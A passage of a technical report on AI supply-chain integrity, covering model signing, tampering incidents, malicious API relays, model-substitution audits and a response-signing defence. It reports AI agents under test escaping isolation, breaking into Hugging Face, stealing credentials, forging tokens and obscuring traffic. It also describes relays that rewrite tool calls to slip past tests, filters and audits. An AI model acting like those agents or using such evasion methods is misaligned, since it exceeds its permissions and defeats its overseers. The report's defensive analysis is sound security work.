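| NVIDIA NGC | NVIDIA says that it has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025 |
| IBM | Signs Granite models as an experimental feature |
| Kaggle | Its upload software signs models and its servers verify them, according to Maruseac, who gave no figures |
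| Hugging Face | Publishers can store a signature file beside a model, but Maruseac did not name it among the hubs that have adopted signing |

NVIDIA is the clearest case, but its instructions have users download the certificate from NVIDIA's own model service each time, so the certificate isn't an independent trust anchor. Users would be safer keeping a certificate they had confirmed some other way.

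Verification is even less established than signing. OpenSSF's working group wants frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX to verify a model before loading it and to stop if the check fails. In July 2026 Maruseac still described this as a future possibility, and Kliukovkin found that verification on the path from storage to server remained manual. An add-on for Kubernetes, the system that KServe runs on, inserts a verification step, but only into deployments that an administrator has labelled.

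A common objection to hashing is that it takes too long, and how much this matters depends on where the model comes from. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%. His 140-gigabyte model took 40.7 minutes to download, or about 57 megabytes per second, and a modern processor can hash much faster than that. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes hashing time as a bigger problem for models of a terabyte or more, and proposes hashing them on the GPU. GPU hashing makes more sense for a server that reads from fast local disks, because hashing could then take longer than reading.

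The Coalition for Secure AI advises verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Kliukovkin's design checks the files once, when the server starts, and then leaves them on a disk where other programs in the same deployment may be able to change them, even if the disk is read-only for the model server. If the model server crashes and restarts on its own, Kubernetes doesn't repeat the check, so the server may load files that somebody has changed since the check.

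## Incidents in which models or AI software were replaced or altered

In 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, while leaving most of its other answers unchanged. It uploaded the edited model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. In 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious file to take over a service that converted models to Safetensors for Hugging Face's users, and then propose altered weights to other developers from Hugging Face's own conversion account. In 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks registered account names that model developers had abandoned. Software that still used the old model names then downloaded the new owner's files.

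All three were demonstrations that a replacement could reach users, not evidence that one had harmed anybody. By 2026, criminals were using the first technique to spread malware, and intruders had entered Hugging Face through another service that processes uploaded files.

### A copied model page

By early May 2026, an attacker had copied the page of OpenAI's privacy-filter model word for word into a new Hugging Face repository with a convincing name, which required no access to OpenAI's account. According to Hive Security, the repository held a script that fetched commands from a remote server and ran an infostealer (malware that collects passwords and other credentials) on Windows machines. Within 18 hours it was the top trending repository, with more than 244,000 downloads.

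HiddenLayer reported the repository and Hugging Face removed it, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026). CipherWatch's headline presents the downloads as 244,000 users, which goes beyond the evidence because download counts can include automated and repeated downloads, and the malware ran only where someone started the script on Windows. Hive Security, whose account is second-hand like CipherWatch's, calls the full impact unknown.

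The script downloaded the malware only at runtime, so scanning the repository's files would not have found it. A signed manifest would have the same limit, because it would cover the script but not whatever the script downloads later.

### Altered releases from genuine projects

In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious releases of ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, in two rounds. PyPI, the public index that distributed them, describes the attack in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). For the first round, the attacker tampered with a cache of files that the project's automated release process on GitHub reused between builds. That process then added the malicious code during the build and published the releases. For the second round, the attacker used an old upload token that the project had never revoked.

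The project's normal releases came with signed provenance records. The first round of malicious releases had genuine records, from which investigators could tell that the malicious code had come through the release process and not from a stolen token. Investigators recognised the second round because it had no such records and no matching activity in the source repository. Installation tools did not yet check for provenance, so the records helped the investigation but did not protect users. PyPI removed all four releases but gives no figure for how many people installed them.

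Attackers have since published malicious packages with valid provenance. On 1 June 2026, someone who had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account pushed malicious commits to two repositories. Within three hours, 32 packages contained credential-stealing malware. Pico's *32 Red Hat Packages Had Valid Provenance. All 32 Were Compromised*, drawing on an analysis by the security firm Wiz, reports that every malicious version had a valid SLSA provenance record.

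These packages are not AI software, but a similar campaign reached companies that build AI. Tech Jack Solutions' *CSA Post-Mortem Confirms 172-Package AI Supply Chain Campaign* summarises findings from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and reports 172 compromised AI-related packages, including the official software kit that programs use to call Mistral's models. The Alliance considers this the first publicly documented attack to produce valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3, by hijacking a legitimate build process. Such an altered kit runs inside the customer's program, before TLS encrypts anything, so it could read or change every prompt and answer.

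The provenance records in these cases were probably true, because the build system they named had made the packages. They did not show that whoever started the build had permission. The Red Hat attacker's commits were not in the main branch's history, so a verifier that accepted only builds from that branch might have rejected the packages.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They had escaped from an isolated test environment and were looking for the solutions to their test. They got in through a malicious dataset that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically.

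In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one server, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also reports that they gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers, but noze's summary of Hugging Face's own findings, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, says they gained such access to several clusters.

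The agents had at least three kinds of access that might have let them alter a model or the software around it:

- They found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone with such a credential can upload new weights to that user's models through the normal interface.
- They obtained a working pair of cloud-storage credentials. OpenAI does not say what that storage held.
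- They could write to Hugging Face's source code. They modified one private repository and opened a draft proposal, which triggered an automated job. The proposal was closed without reaching production.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company's container images (packaged programs ready to run) and published packages were "verified clean". The disclosure makes a weaker claim about public models, datasets and hosted applications, stating only that the company had found no evidence of tampering.

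Hugging Face followed this on 27 July with a full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) states more firmly that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

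According to noze, Hugging Face checked that the images and packages matched their expected hashes. Neither the July disclosure nor noze's summary of the timeline describes how it checked the models. The method matters because the site hosts more than a million of them. Hugging Face keeps models in Git repositories, so it could have reviewed every change made during those days and compared the stored files with the hashes recorded earlier. Reviewing changes would catch a new upload made with a stolen credential, if someone could tell it from the owner's own, and comparing hashes would catch a file overwritten directly in storage.

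The two companies' accounts also seem to differ on the source code. noze reports that the review found no unauthorised commits, but OpenAI says that agents modified a private repository. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach takes the finding to cover only changes that shipped, which would reconcile the two accounts. He also warns that finding no unauthorised package does not mean the agents lacked write access.

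There is no public evidence that anyone changed a hosted model. These agents are unlikely to have done so, because they were looking for test solutions and altered weights would not have helped them. Their aim is a reason to trust that the models were unaltered this time, but it is little evidence of how well the models were protected, since an intruder with the same access and a different aim might have tried to alter them.

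### A trusted name with different contents

The same agents replaced a piece of software inside OpenAI. The test environment fetched programs through Artifactory, a package store that keeps local copies of outside files. Starting on 9 July, agents exploited an unknown flaw to make Artifactory save their own container image under the name of a trusted one. Any test machine that requested the trusted image by name could then have received and run the agents' image.

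OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had used the substitute. It began responding after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity linked to Artifactory, ten days after the attempt started. Of the real cases here, this one is closest to the model swap in the earlier example of the company and its cloud host, because the contents changed while the name stayed the same.

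### Which controls would have helped

In the table below, "yes" means that the user's software would have rejected the altered files if it had made the check. The verdicts are deductions from how each attack worked, except for the role of provenance in the ultralytics case, which PyPI documented. The last row describes a hypothetical case in which the intruders at Hugging Face altered a model.

| Incident | TLS | Encrypted storage | Published hash | Signature from a signer fixed in advance | Build provenance |
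| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonGPT (demonstration) and the copied OpenAI page | No: the real site sent the files | No: the site would encrypt an impostor's upload too | Only if the user got it from the real developer | Yes, if the real developer signs | Yes, if the user requires the real developer's build system |
| Conversion service (demonstration) | No: the real site sent the files | No: the service could submit files normally | No: conversion changes the hash | Yes, but honest conversions would fail too | No, if the hijacked service issued the record |
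| Abandoned names (demonstration) | No: the real site sent the files | No: the new owner could upload normally | Yes, if the user had pinned the old model | Yes, unless the name itself is the expected identity | Yes, on the same condition |
| ultralytics, first round | No: PyPI sent the files | No: the release process uploaded them normally | Only for users who had pinned an older release | No: the project's own process published them | No: the records were genuine |
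| ultralytics, second round | No: PyPI sent the files | No: the stolen token allowed normal uploads | Only for users who had pinned an older release | Yes: the signed record was missing | Yes: the record was missing |
| Red Hat packages | No: the usual source sent the files | No: the attacker published them normally | Only for users who had pinned an older release | No, unless the verifier also required the main branch | No: the records were valid |
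| OpenAI's package store | No: the machines would have reached the real store | No: the store itself saved the substitute | Yes, if machines asked for the image by hash | Yes, if checked before running | Yes, if checked before running |
| Hugging Face, had a model been altered | No: Hugging Face would have sent the altered file | Doubtful: the intruders held credentials for running services | Yes, if the user saved it before the intrusion | Yes, if the publisher kept the key elsewhere | Yes, if the publisher supplied it and the user checked |

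A pinned hash would have helped in most of these incidents, but it doesn't protect users who choose the malicious version to begin with, as people did with the copied OpenAI page.

The July intrusion also shows two ways signatures can fail. At Hugging Face, according to noze, agents stole a key that signed internal identity tokens and used it to make their own cryptographically valid tokens. If publishers left their model-signing keys on the site that hosts their models, an intruder there could sign altered weights in the same way. At OpenAI in June, an agent sent Artifactory a forged administrator token with an invalid signature. Artifactory should have rejected it but, OpenAI reports, returned a new token with a valid signature and administrator rights.

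### Tampering that leaves no report

None of the real compromises described here is known to have changed a model's weights. They involved malicious code, stolen credentials or a substituted program. Attackers may gain more from stolen passwords than from a model that gives false answers, or altered weights may go unnoticed. Malware that steals passwords has to contact an outside server, and security tools scan for such traffic, whereas PoisonGPT only gave a wrong answer about the Moon landing. Incident reports can't show which explanation is right because they omit tampering that nobody detected.

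Intruders can go unrecognised for weeks even when their activity is conspicuous. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it offline. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

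Investigators also depend on the traces an intruder leaves. According to noze, a plain search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered, because the agents had scrambled their traffic. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 510 files retrieved from two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The article notes that the published accounts, though thorough, are reconstructions from what the intrusion left in logging systems. If someone changed a model without leaving a trace in those logs, investigators could find the change only by comparing the stored weights with a hash or copy made earlier and kept out of the intruder's reach.

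## Measurements of services that relay AI API traffic

The operator of a relay can change an AI API's answer on its way to the customer. The customer usually has no other copy to compare it with, because the model generates the answer once and the customer sees only what arrives. An investigator who suspects that someone has altered a stored model, by contrast, can compare it with an older copy. In 2026 several research groups sent test traffic through relays to see what the relays deliver.

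### Where TLS stops

When the company's software opens a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate for its domain name and signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. The two sides then derive shared keys that nobody watching the network can compute. TLS 1.3 sends everything after that in numbered pieces under authenticated encryption, so an outsider can't read them, or alter, reorder or replay them without being detected.

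A relay is the endpoint of one TLS connection to the company and another to the provider, so TLS doesn't protect the answer from the relay. The company enters the relay's address as its API endpoint, so the relay's certificate is genuine and its operator doesn't need to intercept the connection. For example, if the provider's model wrote `pip install requests`, which installs a common Python package, the relay could decrypt the answer and change the command to `pip install reqeusts`, which installs a package the attacker made. TLS would then protect the altered command on its way to the company. Certificate pinning, which makes the client accept only one particular certificate, would confirm only that the company had reached the right relay.

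There may also be more relays than the company knows about. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an article that quotes at length from a study of relays, describes a developer who buys access from a reseller, which gets it from an aggregator. The aggregator uses the commercial gateway OpenRouter, which passes the request to the model's host. The developer sees only the reseller, but each of these services can read and change everything that passes through it.

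An honest relay can't use TLS to prove that it was honest. The operator could save its encrypted session with the provider and give the company the recording and the session keys. The company could then decrypt the recording and check that every authentication tag is valid. But both ends of a TLS connection share the keys for these tags, so the operator could have written a different answer and computed a valid tag for it. The provider's signature covers only the opening exchange, which ends before the model generates any output, so the recording shows at most that the relay connected to the provider. For the same reason, a customer who connects directly can't use a saved session to prove to a court what the provider's model returned.

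### What 428 relays did

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published *Your Agent Is Mine*, the largest test of relays for malicious behaviour. They bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They focused mainly on coding agents, programs in which a model issues commands, known as tool calls, that the user's computer runs.

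*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes how they tested each relay:

1. They registered an account and obtained credentials.
2. They ran a coding agent through the relay in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Its tasks produced realistic shell commands, package installations and file changes.
3. They executed every tool call that came back, watching for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
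4. A separate analysis agent reviewed suspicious executions and classed each as benign, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers also planted cloud credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the private key of an Ethereum wallet. If anyone later used these, the researchers would know that someone had copied them from the traffic.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
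| --- | --- | --- |
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only when a trigger was present | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet, which held under $50 | 0 | 1 |

These counts are probably too low. Liu and colleagues counted an injection only if the relay had rewritten a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control. One of the two relays with triggers injected nothing during its first 50 requests, so a short trial would have missed it. The other altered commands only in Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking its user. Other relays may have had triggers that the tests never set off. Copying a credential doesn't change the traffic, so the researchers could detect a theft only if the thief tried to use the credential. Where relays pass traffic to each other,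 the thief may have been a later relay in the chain rather than the one being tested.

The sample of paid relays is too small to show that they are safer than free ones. One of the 28 paid relays (3.6%) injected code, compared with 2% of the free relays. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

The study also can't be used to estimate how often major gateways attack their users. Liu and colleagues define a router broadly enough to include Amazon Bedrock, Azure and OpenRouter, which all handle readable text, but their sample came from the cheap end of the market. Most of the free relays use one of two open-source templates, and most of the sample came from Chinese-language sites. The study shows that some cheap relays attack their users and that a large gateway would have the technical means to do the same, but it is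 not evidence that any large gateway does.

A relay operator with no bad intentions can still expose its customers. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and strangers routed other people's traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a simple change to a command would have been enough to attack the user. Attackers gained the same kind of access in March 2026 when they compromised LiteLLM, a widely used open-source relay program.

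A company can avoid trusting a third party's relay by running its own, but it then has to keep the software up to date. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports a separate LiteLLM flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make the relay send its provider keys to a server of the user's choice.

### Answers, tool permissions and bills at 20 relays

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 relays from a different part of the market. They sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, had English websites, and took credit cards or PayPal. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. The researchers found candidates through chatbots, community lists and web searches, so this wasn't a random sample either.

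To compare answers, the researchers chose 25 questions per model that the official model usually got right and cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through both the relay and the official API, then flagged relays whose accuracy differed by more than chance would readily explain. In the first round they flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. With so few relays, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best. Some individual results are much clearer. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API.

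The researchers repeated the test on 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later. They flagged nine pairs in both rounds, five only in the first and two only in the second. Most of the five flags that did not recur had rested on small differences and may have been noise. One relay that charged the official price matched Astra in the first round but fell 25 percentage points behind in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes returned the correct answer and sometimes returned that the prize had not yet been awarded. These results are consistent with the relay sending part of its traffic to an older model, but Wu and colleagues could not confirm this.

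A low score doesn't show that a relay swapped the model, because instructions added to the prompt can also lower accuracy. In an early pilot, the official Opus model got 6 of 40 answers right with an instruction to refuse questions it couldn't answer, and 20 of 40 without that instruction. A good score doesn't rule out a swap either. The researchers simulated a relay that replaced some of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheaper models they used for comparison. The test detected the substitution 4% of the time when Luna gave a quarter of the answers, and 78% of the time when it gave half.

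Wu and colleagues also screened 3,332 answers to programming and set-up questions and found no confirmed malicious additions. If the answers were independent, this would put the rate of detectable injection below about 0.09%. The result doesn't contradict the April study, because the researchers tested different relays. They also didn't run tool calls, include secrets or hold long conversations, so they would have missed a relay that attacked only autonomous coding sessions.

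The researchers found that four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls although the request had turned tools off, and 24 of these came from one relay. The official APIs returned none, and neither did any relay in the second round. The calls named a harmless dummy tool and the researchers never ran them, but a client program that relies on the relay to enforce such limits could run a tool it had forbidden. The relays may have changed the setting or lost it when converting requests between API formats.

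To check billing, the researchers compared the input token counts reported for identical requests. For one Astra question, the official API reported 36 tokens, while three relays reported 4,416 or 4,418. In each relay's count, 4,224 tokens were cached, meaning the service had already processed the same text and charged less for it. A fourth relay reported a similar cached surplus for Astra, of 4,216 tokens. A fifth, which seems to wrap requests for a coding program, had a typical surplus of about 59,500 tokens for Opus. The relays may have added long hidden instructions to every request or inflated the count.

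Six relays let customers check their balance automatically, and the deductions at all six matched the reported tokens and listed prices to the cent. One of them was the relay that had reported 4,418 tokens, which cost about 0.09 cents. The 36 tokens would have cost about 0.005 cents at the same prices. The customer had no way to tell whether the model had processed the reported tokens.

### Audits that ask which model is answering

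A relay can cheat by using a different model or by altering the right model's answers, and each requires a different check. If a relay sends every request to the correct model but changes one installation command in 10,000, its answers will look normal in any statistical test of the model. A signature from the provider would expose that change. However, if the provider itself ran a cheaper model, its signatures would still be valid, so a customer would need evidence about the model to detect the substitution.

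Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated checking whether an API serves the expected model as a standard statistical problem. The auditor gives the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. The test compares groups of answers because models choose words partly at random, so individual answers vary.

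The test compares answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose that pairs of answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do pairs from the API, but mixed pairs match at only 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas it would be close to 0 if both groups came from the same model. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as high.

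With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically caught 77.4% of cases in which Gao and colleagues had quantised the model or added a watermark, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It caught nearly all complete model swaps, but only about three quarters of some swaps within the Llama family. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. These endpoints have probably changed since. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses his connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

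In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how a dishonest provider could avoid such audits. When a quantised copy gave only 20% of the answers, the equality test flagged the API about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test seldom detected quantisation even when the quantised copy gave every answer, a much weaker result than Gao and colleagues had reported. Asking the model for its name also failed, because the provider can add an instruction telling it to claim another identity.

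A provider can also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues considered log probabilities the best evidence available from software alone, because they give the probability the model assigned to each token and depend closely on its weights. But many APIs don't return them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

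Newer audits try to detect partial substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method in which the auditor requests short random strings. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. The auditor first collects strings from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to recognise a "tell", a string that the advertised model would rarely produce.

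If a substitute handles a fraction ε of requests and produces a tell with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one tell in m requests is:

1 − (1 − εq)^m

If ε is 0.3 and q is 0.5, each request has a 15% chance of producing a tell, and 20 requests have a 96% chance of producing at least one. This works if the advertised model almost never produces a tell. If it sometimes does, the auditor has to compare how often tells occur, and the number of requests needed grows with 1/ε². Halving the substituted share then quadruples that number.

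Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models available through OpenRouter. With 80 requests and 30% of the answers substituted, it detected 85% of cases on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of cases without substitution. The 85% average covers 218 of 272 pairs of models and excludes 54 that were hard to tell apart, many of them closely related. Excluding these pairs makes IRIS look more effective, because a cheaper, closely related model is an obvious choice for a relay operator who wants to substitute answers without being noticed.

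| Audit | Cost | Reported result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues: compares samples of text | About 250 answers, under $1 | Typically catches 77.4% of altered models, with 5% false positives | Missed a 20% mixture in a later test |
| Zhang and colleagues: looks for unusual random strings | 80 short requests | Catches 85% of mixtures with 30% substituted, with 1.7% false positives | Close relatives, which the 85% leaves out |
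| Wu and colleagues: compares accuracy on selected questions | 125 answers per model | Catches 94% of simulated cases in which the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 gives 10% of Opus's answers | Newer or related substitutes, and changed instructions |

An audit can also flag an honest service. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, which they attribute to differences in quantisation and low-level software. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own temperature (which controls randomness), default instructions and word-repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares an API with a single reference set-up can mistake any of these choices for a different model. Gao and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting an endpoint if it matched either of two common levels of numerical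 precision.

Passing the equality test doesn't prove that a relay is honest either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, used the test and another method and found clear mismatches, including at a service selling GPT-5, but it warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested. Requests for random strings are easy to recognise, so a relay could send them to the genuine model. Customers can make this harder by testing with prompts from their own work, which the equality test allows. Zhang and colleagues also cite an attack called GhostPrint, which trains a weaker model to imitate the answers that identify a stronger one.

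### Whether providers sign their answers

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider whose API let customers check a signature on the tool calls it returned. No major provider seems to have added this feature since. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised on 2 October, still describes provider signatures as something customers are waiting for. Wu and colleagues report that the relay APIs they tested did not support signing or attestation. None of these sources surveyed every provider's documentation, so they could have missed a new or little-publicised feature.

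Some relays offer attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) reports that these relays attest a service that is larger than a plain relay or that transforms the traffic, and that the client can verify the service only after sending its prompt.

For now, the company's simplest protection against a dishonest relay is to connect directly to the provider, so that the TLS connection ends at the provider's server. If the company must use a relay, its software should check each tool call against its own rules before running it, and it should keep passwords and keys out of prompts. Signed answers would not protect those secrets, because the relay reads the request before the provider answers it.

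## Tests of signed and attested API responses

No major provider seems to sign its API responses yet, so testers have to add the signing software themselves. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewriting the Response Path*, on a relay they ran with new-api, a popular open-source relay program. They also measured how much damage a dishonest relay can do without signatures, mainly to people who use coding agents.

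### A changed tool call that passes the tests

In the experiment, the relay changed one field of a tool call the model had written, then had the surrounding text reworded to match. The altered call was still valid, and the agent ran it.

The main test used real bug reports from Django, a framework for building websites. Public tests checked whether each bug fix worked, and a hidden security check looked for a flaw in the same code, such as a way around a login. The relay tried to add the flaw without breaking the fix. This was feasible for 12 of the 18 Django issues, and five models attempted each of those 12, giving 60 instances. Luo and colleagues repeated the test on APPS, a set of programming problems, with 100 problems per model.

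| Result | Django, normal | Django, altered | APPS, normal | APPS, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the public tests | 58.1% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Failed the hidden security check | 10.5% | 69.0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The security figures for APPS count only solutions that passed the public tests. For about 62% of all the altered APPS tasks, therefore, the solution passed the public tests but failed the security test, which a developer would not see.

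The Django result is less clear. Luo and colleagues write that the relay defeated the security check in 69.0% of cases "with public tests still passing", but only 51.7% of the altered fixes passed those tests. Based on their figures, the share of fixes with both outcomes could be anywhere from 21% to 52%.

These percentages all come from single runs. The 60 Django instances are 12 issues, each repeated with five models, so the published 95% confidence interval for the 69.0% figure (57.6% to 77.4%) is probably too narrow. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the difference from 10.5%.

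In a separate case study, Luo and colleagues used the production version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The relay changed one line so that a Django function no longer made users' text safe to display, which would let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. With all five models, the unit tests passed and the agent reported that it had fixed the bug.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They replayed recorded sessions and inserted one malicious tool call into each. They ran each configuration 1,200 times, using 400 malicious calls on each of three programming tasks.

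None of the agents blocked any inserted calls, even in their more restrictive modes. Claude Code's planning mode should only read files, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, which have no effect on a call that the relay adds later. Automatic review also failed, because the agents sent their review requests through the same relay. Fu and colleagues didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the results don't show what an attentive developer would have caught.

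Extra checks on the user's machine blocked some of the malicious calls. A list of approved web domains and packages blocked 31% to 44%, and a second model that reviewed each call blocked 39% to 64%. However, 9% to 53% of the calls that the reviewing models blocked were harmless. The researchers also had to connect to these models directly, bypassing the relay, and a company that can do that could often send its main traffic directly as well.

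### How well the tampering hides

Luo and colleagues tested disguised responses with Model Equality Testing, the statistical audit by Gao and colleagues described earlier, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The audit flagged 54.2% of the disguised runs, whereas it would have flagged about 5% if the disguise were perfect. This contradicts their claim that a disguised response is "statistically indistinguishable from an honest one".

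An audit still wouldn't necessarily protect a developer, because it can't identify which answer the relay changed and, as explained earlier, would miss a relay that altered very few. The experiment shows that the disguise makes tampering harder to detect, which is a weaker claim than Luo and colleagues make.

The altered line appears in the diff, the list of edited lines that developers review before accepting a fix. It looks plausible and a busy reviewer may well miss it, but one who knows how Django handles unsafe text could notice it. Luo and colleagues also claim that nothing a developer normally inspects, including the diff, would reveal the change, though they acknowledge elsewhere that a monitor inspecting the edits can catch some of them. Rewording the text also takes an extra model call, which roughly doubles token use on the affected turns and could show up in the customer's usage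 records.

Automatic content filters did worse. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best one detected 30% of the altered tool calls on APPS and 9% on Django. Most filters look for suspicious content, and these calls contained ordinary code.

### Signing only what the agent executes

The defence that Luo and colleagues propose, sign-c, puts a signing gateway in front of the model and a small checking program, called a shim, beside the agent. The gateway should belong to the provider. It works as follows:

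1. The shim signs the request and sends it through the relay. The gateway checks the signature and passes the request to the model.
2. The gateway reduces the model's reply to the parts that control the agent. These are the tool calls, in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the finish reason, which records why the model stopped.
3. It writes these parts in canonical form, a fixed layout that gives the same bytes for the same content.
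4. It signs four values together: the session, the turn number, a hash of the request and a hash of the canonical reply.
5. The shim recomputes these values from the request it sent and the reply it received. It lets the agent act only if they match the signed ones and the signature is valid.

The session, turn and request stop the relay from reusing an old answer. If the relay returned Monday's signed tool call in reply to Tuesday's request, the tool call would match its hash but the other values would not.

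The canonical form is necessary because relays often read a message and write it out again. For example, these two lines mean the same thing to a program:

`{"tool": "run_tests", "folder": "src"}`

`{"folder":"src","tool":"run_tests"}`

The two lines have different hashes because the fields are in a different order and the spaces are gone. A signature over the raw bytes would fail verification even though the relay had not changed the content. Converting both lines to canonical form before hashing makes them identical.

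Luo and colleagues varied how much of the reply the gateway signed, using 439 pairs of original and altered APPS responses. When the gateway signed less than the full tool call, the shim did not detect the tampering. When it signed both the full tool call and the text, the shim rejected every response that the relay had reformatted.

A dishonest relay could also remove the signature, which would work if the shim accepted unsigned replies. CryptoTensors allows the same downgrade when someone deletes a file's encryption fields. To prevent it, before any traffic arrives, the shim is configured with the provider's public key and a rule that replies on this route must be signed, and it treats a missing signature as a failure. The relay can still withhold the reply, but the user will notice that.

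The key and the rule have to reach the shim by a route that the relay doesn't control. The shim can fetch them from the provider's own domain over a direct TLS connection, or they can be included in the shim's software. If the relay's operator also supplies the shim, the operator can substitute a different key.

### How far the sign-c results go

The shim rejected every altered response in the tests. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, the relay's attack worked in 74.6% of cases without sign-c and in none with it. The agent completed 80.9% of its tasks with sign-c, compared with 87.2% when there was no attack. Luo and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may arise because rejecting an altered response doesn't recover the original.

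The median added time was 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took to answer. The share would be about 0.3% for a model that answered in one second, which is still negligible.

The shim also wrongly rejected none of the 694 unaltered AgentDojo responses it checked, though this result is consistent with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%. More importantly, the relay in this test only reordered fields and changed spacing. Luo and colleagues did not test replies that a relay reassembles from a stream or converts from one provider's format to another's. Relays commonly do both, and providers use different names for the same finish reason.

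Several kinds of tampering remain possible:

- **Text for the user:** The signature doesn't cover ordinary prose. A relay could change a factual answer, or tell the user to run a harmful command by hand.
- **Code inside the text:** Some agents run code that the model writes in its reply instead of using tool calls. Sign-c would need a wider canonical form to cover this code.
- **The prompt:** Luo and colleagues define the canonical form only for tool calls and the finish reason, so it is unclear how much of a written prompt the request hash covers. If it leaves the prompt out, a relay could change the question, and the gateway would correctly sign whatever tool call the model then chose.
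- **The choice of model:** Luo and colleagues say that a reply from a different model would fail because its key wouldn't match. This works only if each model has its own key, yet they also say that a provider needs just one key pair.

Sign-c has an optional second layer that encrypts the message body between the shim and the gateway, leaving only routing details readable. The encryption is authenticated, so it should prevent changes to the prompt and the prose too.

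No provider took part in the experiment. The signing gateway ran on the researchers' own relay system, and they argue that a provider's signing software would do the same work. That is reasonable for the cryptography, but a provider would also have to manage keys and support every version of an API.

### Signing streams and declared changes

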